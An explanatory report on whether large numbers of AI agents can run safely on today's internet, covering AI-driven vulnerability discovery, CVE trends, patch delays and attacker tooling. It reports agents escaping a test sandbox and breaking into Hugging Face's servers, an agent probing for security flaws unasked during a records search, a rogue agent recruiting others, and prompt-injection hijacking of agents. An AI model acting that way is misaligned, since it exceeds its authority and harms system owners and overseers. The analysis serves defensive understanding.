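# Whether Large Numbers of Capable AI Agents Can Run Safely on Today's Internet

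## What it would mean for agents to run safely on today's internet

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. Agents do much of their work over the internet, which runs on software with a great many bugs. Some of these bugs let outsiders break into computers. Human hackers have used them for decades, and agents can now use them too. The question is whether very large numbers of capable agents can work safely on this network, given that its owners will fix many of the bugs late and some never.

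Companies are already deploying large numbers of agents on the assumption that the internet can handle them. In November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a conference that Agent 365, a product for managing business agents, already had 50 million of them (Duprey, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expects billions of people to have a personal agent within five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*).

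Others doubt that the network is ready. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The security specialists who spoke to Sabin for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) disagreed about this. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, considered a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many separate networks and technologies, and said it would be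 more useful to ask what "take over" means in operational terms. The word "safely" also needs an operational definition, and it helps to start with the agents themselves.

### Agents and copies

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) points out that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. The idea of artificial agency goes back to the cybernetics of the 1940s. The term now covers systems that carry out professional and personal tasks with limited human involvement, such as those catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

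Agents differ from early chatbots mostly in what surrounds the model. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) traces the change from models such as GPT-3, which took in a prompt and returned text, with no lasting memory and no access to other programs. Over 2023 and 2024 developers added memory, outside tools and web browsing, and by 2025 they were building systems in which several specialised agents work together.

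A modern agent runs in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for instance to open a web page or run a command. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. This continues until the model reports that the task is done or the time or money runs out. Web pages and emails written by strangers reach the model as text, just as the owner's instructions do, and this matters a good deal for security.

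In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published an email that gives some idea of what such an agent can do. The sender claimed to be an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. According to the email, someone had given the agent a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a budget for running the model, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. The rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked. The agent reported setting up its own mail server to send the message. It is hard to tell from the email alone how much a person was involved, but nothing in the set-up is unusual.

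That would be one copy. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Whoever holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model many times at once, and each running instance is a copy. Copies of one model start out identical and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read since. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, counts agents in much the same way, with each continuously running session as one agent. Nadella's 50 million are entries in a registry. An entry may sit idle or run as many copies at the same time, so his figure can't be compared directly with a count of running copies.

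As of December 2026, the strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can write complex software, search other people's software for flaws and break into networks. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Models are still uneven at open-ended work. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own tasks in November, none met the standard it sets for employees.

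### From a flaw to a break-in

Suppose a town library keeps its catalogue on a web server. The programmer who wrote the catalogue software forgot a check, so a visitor who sends an unusual request receives a page meant for staff. This is a vulnerability, or flaw, meaning a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. The flaw does no harm by itself and may remain for years.

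Then somebody writes a few lines of code that send the right request. Working code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability is called an exploit. The intruder runs it and gains access to the staff page, which contains the librarian's password. A password, key or token that gives access to a system is called a credential. Credentials are valuable because the intruder can now log in as the librarian without needing another flaw. The last stage is spread. The librarian used the same password for the town's payroll system, so the intruder logs in there too and looks for a way to the next machine. A program that spreads this way by copying itself from machine to machine, without human help, is called a worm.

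Many break-ins skip the early stages, because an intruder who finds a password in an old leak does not need a software flaw. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, found that agents in recently reported cases had relied on stolen logins and on keys that their owners had left exposed.

The library's danger also changes over time. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maker has no fix for it, usually because the maker does not know about it. Suppose a researcher reports the flaw and the maker publishes a patch, a change to the program that removes it. The flaw is then publicly known, and specialists call it an n-day. It usually gets an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which is also called CVE. The announcement helps the library, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw.

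The library is protected only when someone installs the patch on its server. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given machine, and it can be an hour or several years. The gap may never close if the server is a legacy system, meaning old software or hardware still in use that is hard or impossible to update. This is the case if the maker has stopped issuing patches for the server or if it cannot run the new version. Long patch gaps and legacy systems are common in public services. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can need years to patch software and build defences.

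A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, and developers commonly test agents inside one. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes experiments with an agent that could run commands on a computer. More than 75% of malicious commands succeeded without a sandbox, while a sandbox blocked nearly all of them. But a sandbox is software that somebody has to set up properly. An agent that books flights or answers customers also needs internet access to be useful, so its owner must let it reach some systems outside the sandbox.

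### Three routes to a break-in

Agents lead to break-ins in three ways: attackers direct them at a target, they break in unasked while doing an ordinary task, or someone other than their owner takes them over.

Attackers who direct agents are the most familiar case, because a human wants the break-in and uses the agent as a tool. In September 2026, Sabin reports, researchers at Google and Anthropic described new cases of state-backed and criminal hackers who had automated attacks with groups of agents. A company that runs its own model can refuse such requests and close the account, but Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some attackers who ran into Claude's safeguards had moved to open models. Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can use one without a company being able to refuse the requests.

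Agents can break into systems even when there is no attacker and nobody has asked them to. Sabin describes an agent that was asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it ran into obstacles, it began testing for security flaws as another way to get the records, though nobody had mentioned hacking. The most serious known example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

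Researchers disagree about how to interpret such events. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the sandboxes were "extremely lax". Amodei sees misalignment, or behaviour that the agents' makers did not intend, and expects it to become more dangerous as capability grows. The dispute makes little difference to the server's owner, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. Engineers could fix a badly built sandbox fairly soon, whereas a fault in training would be present in every copy of the model.

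In the third route, the owner is honest and the agent is doing its job, but an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. This is called agent hijacking or prompt injection. The attacker gains access to whatever the owner entrusted to the agent, which may include a mailbox and several credentials. Attackers can also get in through ordinary flaws in the software around the model. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on two authorised test attacks against commercial agent products, and observes that many of the flaws now appearing in AI systems are of kinds long known from older software. A two-week experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents.

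One attack can also combine these routes. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that, in October 2026, was searching the internet for exposed AI models and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. If a person launched the agent, this was a directed attack that worked by takeover.

The three routes are still worth distinguishing because different people can block them. Amodei (2026) makes part of this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where misuse for cyberattacks depends on developers' safeguards, and loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model and how well they can look inside it. Takeover also depends on the agent's owner, who chooses what the agent may read and which credentials it holds. All three routes then rely on the same flaws and passwords, so a patched server is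 harder to enter by any of them.

### What "safely" can mean

People who call agents safe or unsafe on the internet often have different standards in mind. This report considers three: no harm at all, no more harm than people cause now, and harm that defenders can contain. Whether agents can run safely depends on which standard is applied.

*No harm at all* is the strictest standard, and the internet does not meet it even without agents. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, with no attacker involved. Agents could cause similar trouble. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes an imagined day in 2028 when a minor bug sets off millions of agents. Each does its job correctly, but together they bring down cloud services, power supplies and markets without anyone breaking into anything.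 Even a perfect defence against break-ins would therefore not meet this standard, though the standard is still right for a few systems, such as the controls of a power station.

*No more harm than people cause now* is a comparison, so it needs a baseline and a decision about what to count. Suppose agents cause a tenth as many break-ins per task as human workers, but carry out a hundred times as many tasks as people did. Agents would then cause ten times as many break-ins as people did, even though each task is safer. The total number of break-ins is a better measure than the rate per task because the network has to withstand all of them.

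Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists polls, conducted with the polling firm Ipsos in June and September 2026, that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This early evidence is somewhat reassuring, but three months is a short time, and a poll of adults would miss a break-in at a water company whose customers never noticed it.

*Harm that defenders can contain* allows for break-ins if someone notices them, stops the agents and restores the systems before the damage spreads widely. The volume of agent activity already makes break-ins hard to notice. Duprey reports that Microsoft's customers had audited more than 7.6 billion agent activities by October 2026, five times the figure a quarter earlier. No human staff could read that many records. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous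 participant expected people to lose track of the millions of agents in operation.

Stopping the agents depends on who controls the computers they run on. *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, predicts 2.5 agents for every human and still wants a kill switch. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that a swarm is easier to restrain than an ordinary botnet, because a commercial provider can cut it off and an attacker with an open model still has to pay for computing power. But Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told Ortutay that if an agent found its way onto outside hardware, its developer could not reach it, and the people paying for that hardware might not know it was there.

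Containment also depends on whose systems are attacked. A company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, while a school with one part-time technician may not notice a break-in until it receives a ransom demand. An attack that Google could contain could close the school for weeks, so anyone who applies this standard has to decide whose systems it covers.

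## The flaws in deployed software and how fast AI finds them

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of breaches that start with a software vulnerability at about 31%. The rest start in other ways, such as with a stolen password. Software flaws could become a more common way in, because agents have made them much cheaper to find. Before that, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an attacker might spend many months of costly human effort on a single bug in a well-defended program like Mozilla's Firefox browser.

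### Why running software has so many flaws

Programmers usually build much of a program from open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that anyone may read and reuse, and those libraries often depend on other libraries. One mistake can therefore end up in thousands of products whose makers have never looked at the code that contains it. Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep a log of events, had a flaw that let strangers run their own commands on a company's servers. The flaw affected about 17,000 Java packages when it became public in 2021. Bajaj and colleagues also describe flaws in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that runs in 350 million cars and more than a billion small connected devices.

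Much of the most important code is in C and C++, which leave the programmer to keep track of the computer's memory. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that operating systems, web browsers and core utilities all rely on such languages. Suppose a program sets aside room for 100 characters and a visitor sends 200. In a memory-safe language such as Java or Rust, the program would normally stop with an error. In C, if the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. Replacing C and C++ code is slow. Mozilla was early to adopt Rust but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. Rust also prevents only some kinds of flaw.

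Commercial pressure adds more flaws. Customers notice a late product or a missing feature right away, but they may never notice a missing security check. Even rich companies ship simple mistakes. In the core of Apple's operating systems, a programmer wrote a comment explaining that the program should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the line of code below the comment tested for the opposite. Apple shipped the flaw in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues, whose agents found it, call it trivial to spot for anyone who reads that line and knows what to look for.

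Few people are good at this kind of reading, and there is far too much code for them to read. The Linux kernel alone has more than 30 million lines. The researcher Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes the result as sparse sampling, in which attackers and defenders each search a small part of the world's code, mostly different parts. So when defenders fix the flaws they have found, they remove few of the ones that attackers know about. Chauvin also thinks nobody had ever searched most of the open-source code that Anthropic scanned in 2026.

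### Fuzzing and what it misses

Before AI models were good enough at finding flaws, security teams automated the search mainly by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on random input, such as millions of garbled video files, and records which ones crash it. Better fuzzers also track which parts of the program each file reaches. When a file reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and tries small variations on it, so the tests gradually get deeper into the program. Testers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that raises an alarm whenever the program touches memory it shouldn't, because many such errors don't cause a crash by themselves.

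Fuzzing has found a great many flaws, but setting it up for each program takes skilled work. Chauvin notes that for many critical projects, the fuzzers in Google's free OSS-Fuzz service reach only a small part of the code. Fuzzing mostly can't reach network protocols, because the code worth testing runs only after the other side of the connection responds sensibly.

Fuzzers also miss flaws that only an unusual input triggers. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues describe a mistake in it that dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. It shows up only when a video frame consists of tens of thousands of pieces. Real frames have a handful, and random changes to real videos are very unlikely to produce so many. Every fuzzer and human reviewer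 missed the flaw for 16 years.

Fuzzing is also weak at finding flaws that depend on timing. Google has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2016, yet one flaw survived there from January 2022 to March 2026. It was triggered only when two operations in different parts of the networking code overlapped within a very short window. A fuzzer that looks for newly reached code gets no signal that it is close to such a flaw, because it has already run both parts. Bajaj and colleagues found the flaw by combining fuzzing with an AI agent that read the code, worked out which functions could interfere with each other, and directed the fuzzer to concentrate on them.

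### How an agent searches code

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026, with a simple set-up. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access, started an agent there, and gave it a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability.

The agent first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet would get a 5. Many copies of the agent then worked in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy worked on a different file so that they would not all report the same flaw.

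A copy would read its file and form a guess, perhaps that nobody had checked the length of some field. It then wrote an input to test the guess, ran the program, and revised or dropped the guess based on the result. It reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a working demonstration. Another agent then decided whether the flaw was real and important enough to pursue. This removed reports that were technically correct but described flaws that would affect one user in a million. Human specialists checked the most serious reports again before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

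The method is practical because the agents run the program. Mozilla's engineers had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4, that only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the improvement to agents that build and run their own tests. For memory errors, the sanitizer shows clearly whether a test has triggered one. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found this way, and all of them were real.

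Flaws in a program's logic are harder to confirm than memory errors. If a program shows a page to the wrong person, nothing crashes, and someone has to decide whether the programmers meant that person to see it. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so their low rate of false alarms may not carry over to logic flaws.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

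### What Mythos Preview found

At first, Anthropic gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest, a serious flaw in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely.

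Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first totals on 22 May. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Separately, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. One of the real flaws, in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine.

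Nine in ten is a good hit rate, but the model seems to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws about five months into the project. Among the entries with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Garrity suspects that the model judged severity generically, without expert guidance on how to rate it. Maintainers may also have some reason to understate the flaws in their own code, so the true share could lie between the two figures.

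Garrity doubts the hit rate too, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a maintainer can reject a bad report in an afternoon, while a real flaw needs a patch and a new release, so most rejections are recorded before most fixes. The withdrawals are also only about 9% of the ledger's 2,736 findings, close to the error rate Anthropic's reviewers had found. Most of the remaining entries were still open, so the final rate could be better or worse.

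A more basic complaint is that outsiders can check very little of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. But almost none of the flaws had a fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. As a partial answer, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the company already had it in April.

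Mozilla's results are easier to trust, because Mozilla had to fix the bugs in its own product. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including bugs from other sources, it fixed 423 security bugs that month, whereas in 2025 it usually fixed 20 to 30 a month. One of the bugs it has described publicly was 15 years old, and another was 20. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

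A bug with a high rating may not be enough on its own to take over somebody's computer, because Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox and an attacker normally has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla also assumes that any memory error of a certain type might be exploitable, and usually spends its time fixing more bugs instead of testing whether each one is. According to the logs, the model repeatedly tried a route out of the sandbox that human researchers had used before, but failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

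### How much of the jump came from the model

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, examines the public evidence and is more cautious than these numbers might suggest about whether Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws than anything before it. The paper separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it.

Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). In Anthropic's own comparison, the models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181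 times.

The best models already scored close to the maximum on every comparable test of finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at published CVEs from 21 large organisations instead. The number of high- or critical-severity CVEs was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending also rose, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

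Several pieces of evidence support this. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. Bajaj and colleagues found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel using ordinary, publicly available models, and more than 20 of these have received CVE numbers. Mythos Preview found very little in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and that several AI scanners had already checked. Only one of the model's five reported findings was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model did better than the earlier tools.

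Mozilla's engineers fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148 using Opus 4.6, and two versions later they found 271 with Mythos Preview. By their account, they had also greatly improved the system that directs the model and filters its reports, so the better model explains only part of the increase.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. This still helps, because people spend a lot of time checking reports. Epoch AI's conclusion also means that older, more widely available models have much of this restricted model's ability to find flaws, and an attacker who can pay for enough runs can use them.

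In any case, AI is finding flaws much faster than before. In August 2025, finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used purpose-built systems to find 18 zero-days in open-source software. Less than a year later, Anthropic's partners had found thousands. A competition has tighter limits on time and money than an industry-wide search, but those limits can't explain all of the difference.

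### Why the number of reports does not measure danger

The public catalogue of known flaws has also grown quickly. It gained 48,185 CVE entries in 2025, according to the security company Trend Micro, up from roughly 40,000 the year before. In mid-2026, forecasters expected about 66,000 for the year. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the year's actual total passed 100,000 on 13 November. Trackers differ slightly. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count that day as 100,222 and CVE.ICU's the next morning as 97,664.

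Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches. VulnCheck credits only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, directly to Anthropic. The rest of the growth comes from many companies and researchers who search code with AI tools. Epoch AI adds that part of the rise may reflect more people looking for bugs.

The total is an unreliable measure of how dangerous the internet has become, partly because one entry can cover many flaws. Mozilla put 316 Firefox bugs into three CVE entries in April. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains that VulnCheck and the code-hosting company GitHub have been adding old flaws that nobody had catalogued before, which raises the total without any new discovery. The catalogue also leaves out flaws that have been found but not yet published, including most of those Anthropic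 has found.

Entries also differ greatly in importance. A flaw in an abandoned hobby project adds as much to the total as one in wolfSSL. Trend Micro reports that the share of entries rated critical has roughly halved as the total has risen. Even the ratings can mislead, because each one covers a single flaw. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both described Mythos Preview combining several minor flaws into a serious attack.

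The most important figure is how many flaws attackers exploit. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. For 2026, KIberblick cites a VulnCheck figure of about 1.4%, which VulnCheck describes as stable. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws.

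Narrower counts show slower growth. The Next Web reports that in July VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers had exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Google's researchers, who use a different method, found a clear rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Over those eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

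So far, attackers have not kept up with the number of reported flaws. In 2025, about 4,000 new flaws were rated critical, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of those known to be under attack. Chauvin thinks attackers did not have the time to do more. If the shortage of skilled labour accounts for most of that gap, agents that write exploits could close it, and that is the skill in which Mythos Preview clearly improved on earlier models.

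### New flaws in new code

Companies keep adding code while the search for flaws continues, and AI models now write much of it. The number of new flaws depends on how many mistakes the models make per line, how much code they produce, and how many of the mistakes are caught before release. Code with fewer mistakes per line could still add more flaws in total if there is much more of it.

The CVE catalogue is a poor guide to whether AI-written code is better or worse than human code. Its entries do not normally record who or what wrote the faulty line. Flaws also take a long time to surface. Apple's inverted test lasted two and a half years, and FFmpeg's mistake lasted far longer. Most of the flaws listed today were therefore written by human programmers, and many flaws in code that models wrote in 2025 and 2026 may not appear for years. A fair comparison would have to give people and models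 the same programming tasks and search their code equally hard for flaws.

Mozilla's engineers believe they can eventually find all the bugs in Firefox, because people designed the browser in separate parts that a person can understand. But they worry that if models write more of the code, programs might become too complicated for anyone to follow. The bugs could also become more complicated, perhaps faster than bug-finding tools improve.

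Agents can also check code before it ships. Mozilla plans to scan every change to Firefox as programmers submit it, and Chauvin expects new code to contain few vulnerabilities once this becomes normal practice. Users don't have to install a patch for a flaw caught at that stage. But developers have to run the scan and act on the results, which is much easier for a browser maker with a dedicated security team than for volunteers who maintain a small library in their spare time.

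## The delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix

Several groups of people have to act before a fix reaches a vulnerable machine, and AI has sped up their work much less than it has sped up the search for flaws.

### From report to fix

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in an open-source component of the town library's catalogue software. The person or organization running the agent first reports the flaw privately to the component's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers then triage the report by checking whether it is correct, whether they already know about the flaw, and how urgent it is. Next they write a fix, test it and release a new version of the component. The company that makes the catalogue software has to build that version into its product and release an update. Finally, somebody at the library has to install the update and restart the server.

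Until the fix is released, secrecy gives the library some protection. The finder usually agrees to an embargo, a period in which nobody discusses the flaw in public so that the maintainers can prepare a fix.

On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) records how far the flaws that its models find in open-source software have moved through these stages.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
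| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The rows are not a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review.

Triage causes the first long delay. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would have taken nearly two more years, even if the models had found nothing new. By 2 November the total had grown by almost 9,000.

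The maintainers are the next bottleneck. They had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them and had not yet replied to 1,452 reports. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so that share should rise.

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, whose earlier review of Anthropic's ledger was also critical, found a much lower share. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed, a repair rate of about 4%. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes.

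It is unclear why the ledger lists 217 fixes when the dashboard lists 629, but the lower figure is probably too low. Garrity has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and software makers usually publish a CVE together with a fix. The ledger also covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic handles itself, so it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Neither figure therefore measures how much Project Glasswing has repaired overall. But most of the reported open-source flaws remain unfixed, whether the true share repaired is 4% or 12%.

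The ledger also marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity emphasizes these entries and seems to misread them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The duplicates still take up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them before it noticed they were duplicates.

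### Overloaded maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and every report takes time to check, even if it turns out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said in November that Anthropic had sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on the other nine.

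This result is poor compared with the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed as real. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, which explains part of the difference. The standards also differ. The reviewers count a bug as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker normally can't reach the faulty code. A maintainer may reasonably decide that such a bug is not a vulnerability.

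To address its shortage of reviewers, Anthropic offers OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and leaves the triage to the maintainers. Maintainers who join hear about flaws sooner. But Garrity objects that the service shifts the work onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help, and the curl reports suggest he is right.

Companies with large security teams have responded much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month, as described earlier. Hendrix and Faler note that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, a record at the time. Krebs on Security reported that the company fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year.

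A release schedule can also add to the delay. If a company releases fixes once a month, a fix that just misses one release waits about four weeks for the next. The company can release an urgent fix early, but each extra release makes more work for its customers.

### How long owners take to install a fix

Customers struggle to keep up even with the normal schedule. Chauvin writes that organisations commonly have backlogs of tens of thousands of unpatched flaws, counting each affected machine separately, and take several weeks on average to deal with one. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that flaws attackers had exploited typically take three months to patch, though owners have the most reason to fix these quickly.

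Organizations spend much of this time finding out what they need to patch. The town library may not know that its catalogue contains the faulty component, because the catalogue's maker chose that component. A large company has the same problem on thousands of machines, some set up by employees who have since left. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos Preview had found, which is not an option for a school with one part-time technician.

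### Why a fix helps attackers

A programmer fixes a flaw by changing the code that contains it, and anybody can then compare the old and new versions to see what changed. If only the new version checks the length of a message, an attacker knows to try a message that is too long. The change is public in open-source software, and a skilled attacker can work it out from the finished program when the source code isn't available.

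Releasing a fix protects the owners who install it but puts the others at greater risk, because any attacker can then learn about a flaw that perhaps only the finder and the maintainers knew about before.

Maintainers have sometimes tried to hide a security fix among ordinary changes until most users have updated. This works less well when an agent can read every change to a project with little effort. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, which weakens the embargoes open-source projects rely on. He proposes that projects write and release their fixes faster.

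### Tools that turn patches into exploits

Turning a fix into an exploit used to take a specialist, who could work on only a few flaws at a time. Mythos Preview succeeded at a similar task in Anthropic's Firefox test, where it started from known flaws.

Attackers are now automating the work too. In November 2026 Google's threat researchers described a tool called exploit_agent, which they had found on an attacker's internet-exposed server. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that the tool watched popular web applications for security updates. When an update appeared, the tool compared the code before and after, worked out which flaw the update had removed, wrote an exploit and launched it, all without human involvement. Arghire (2026) describes in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* a wider move among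 state-backed and criminal groups towards frameworks in which several agents work together.

One server is weak evidence of how common such tools are, and it is unclear how often this tool's exploits worked. Attackers were also fast before they had this tool. CJ Moses of Amazon reported that groups linked to China tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

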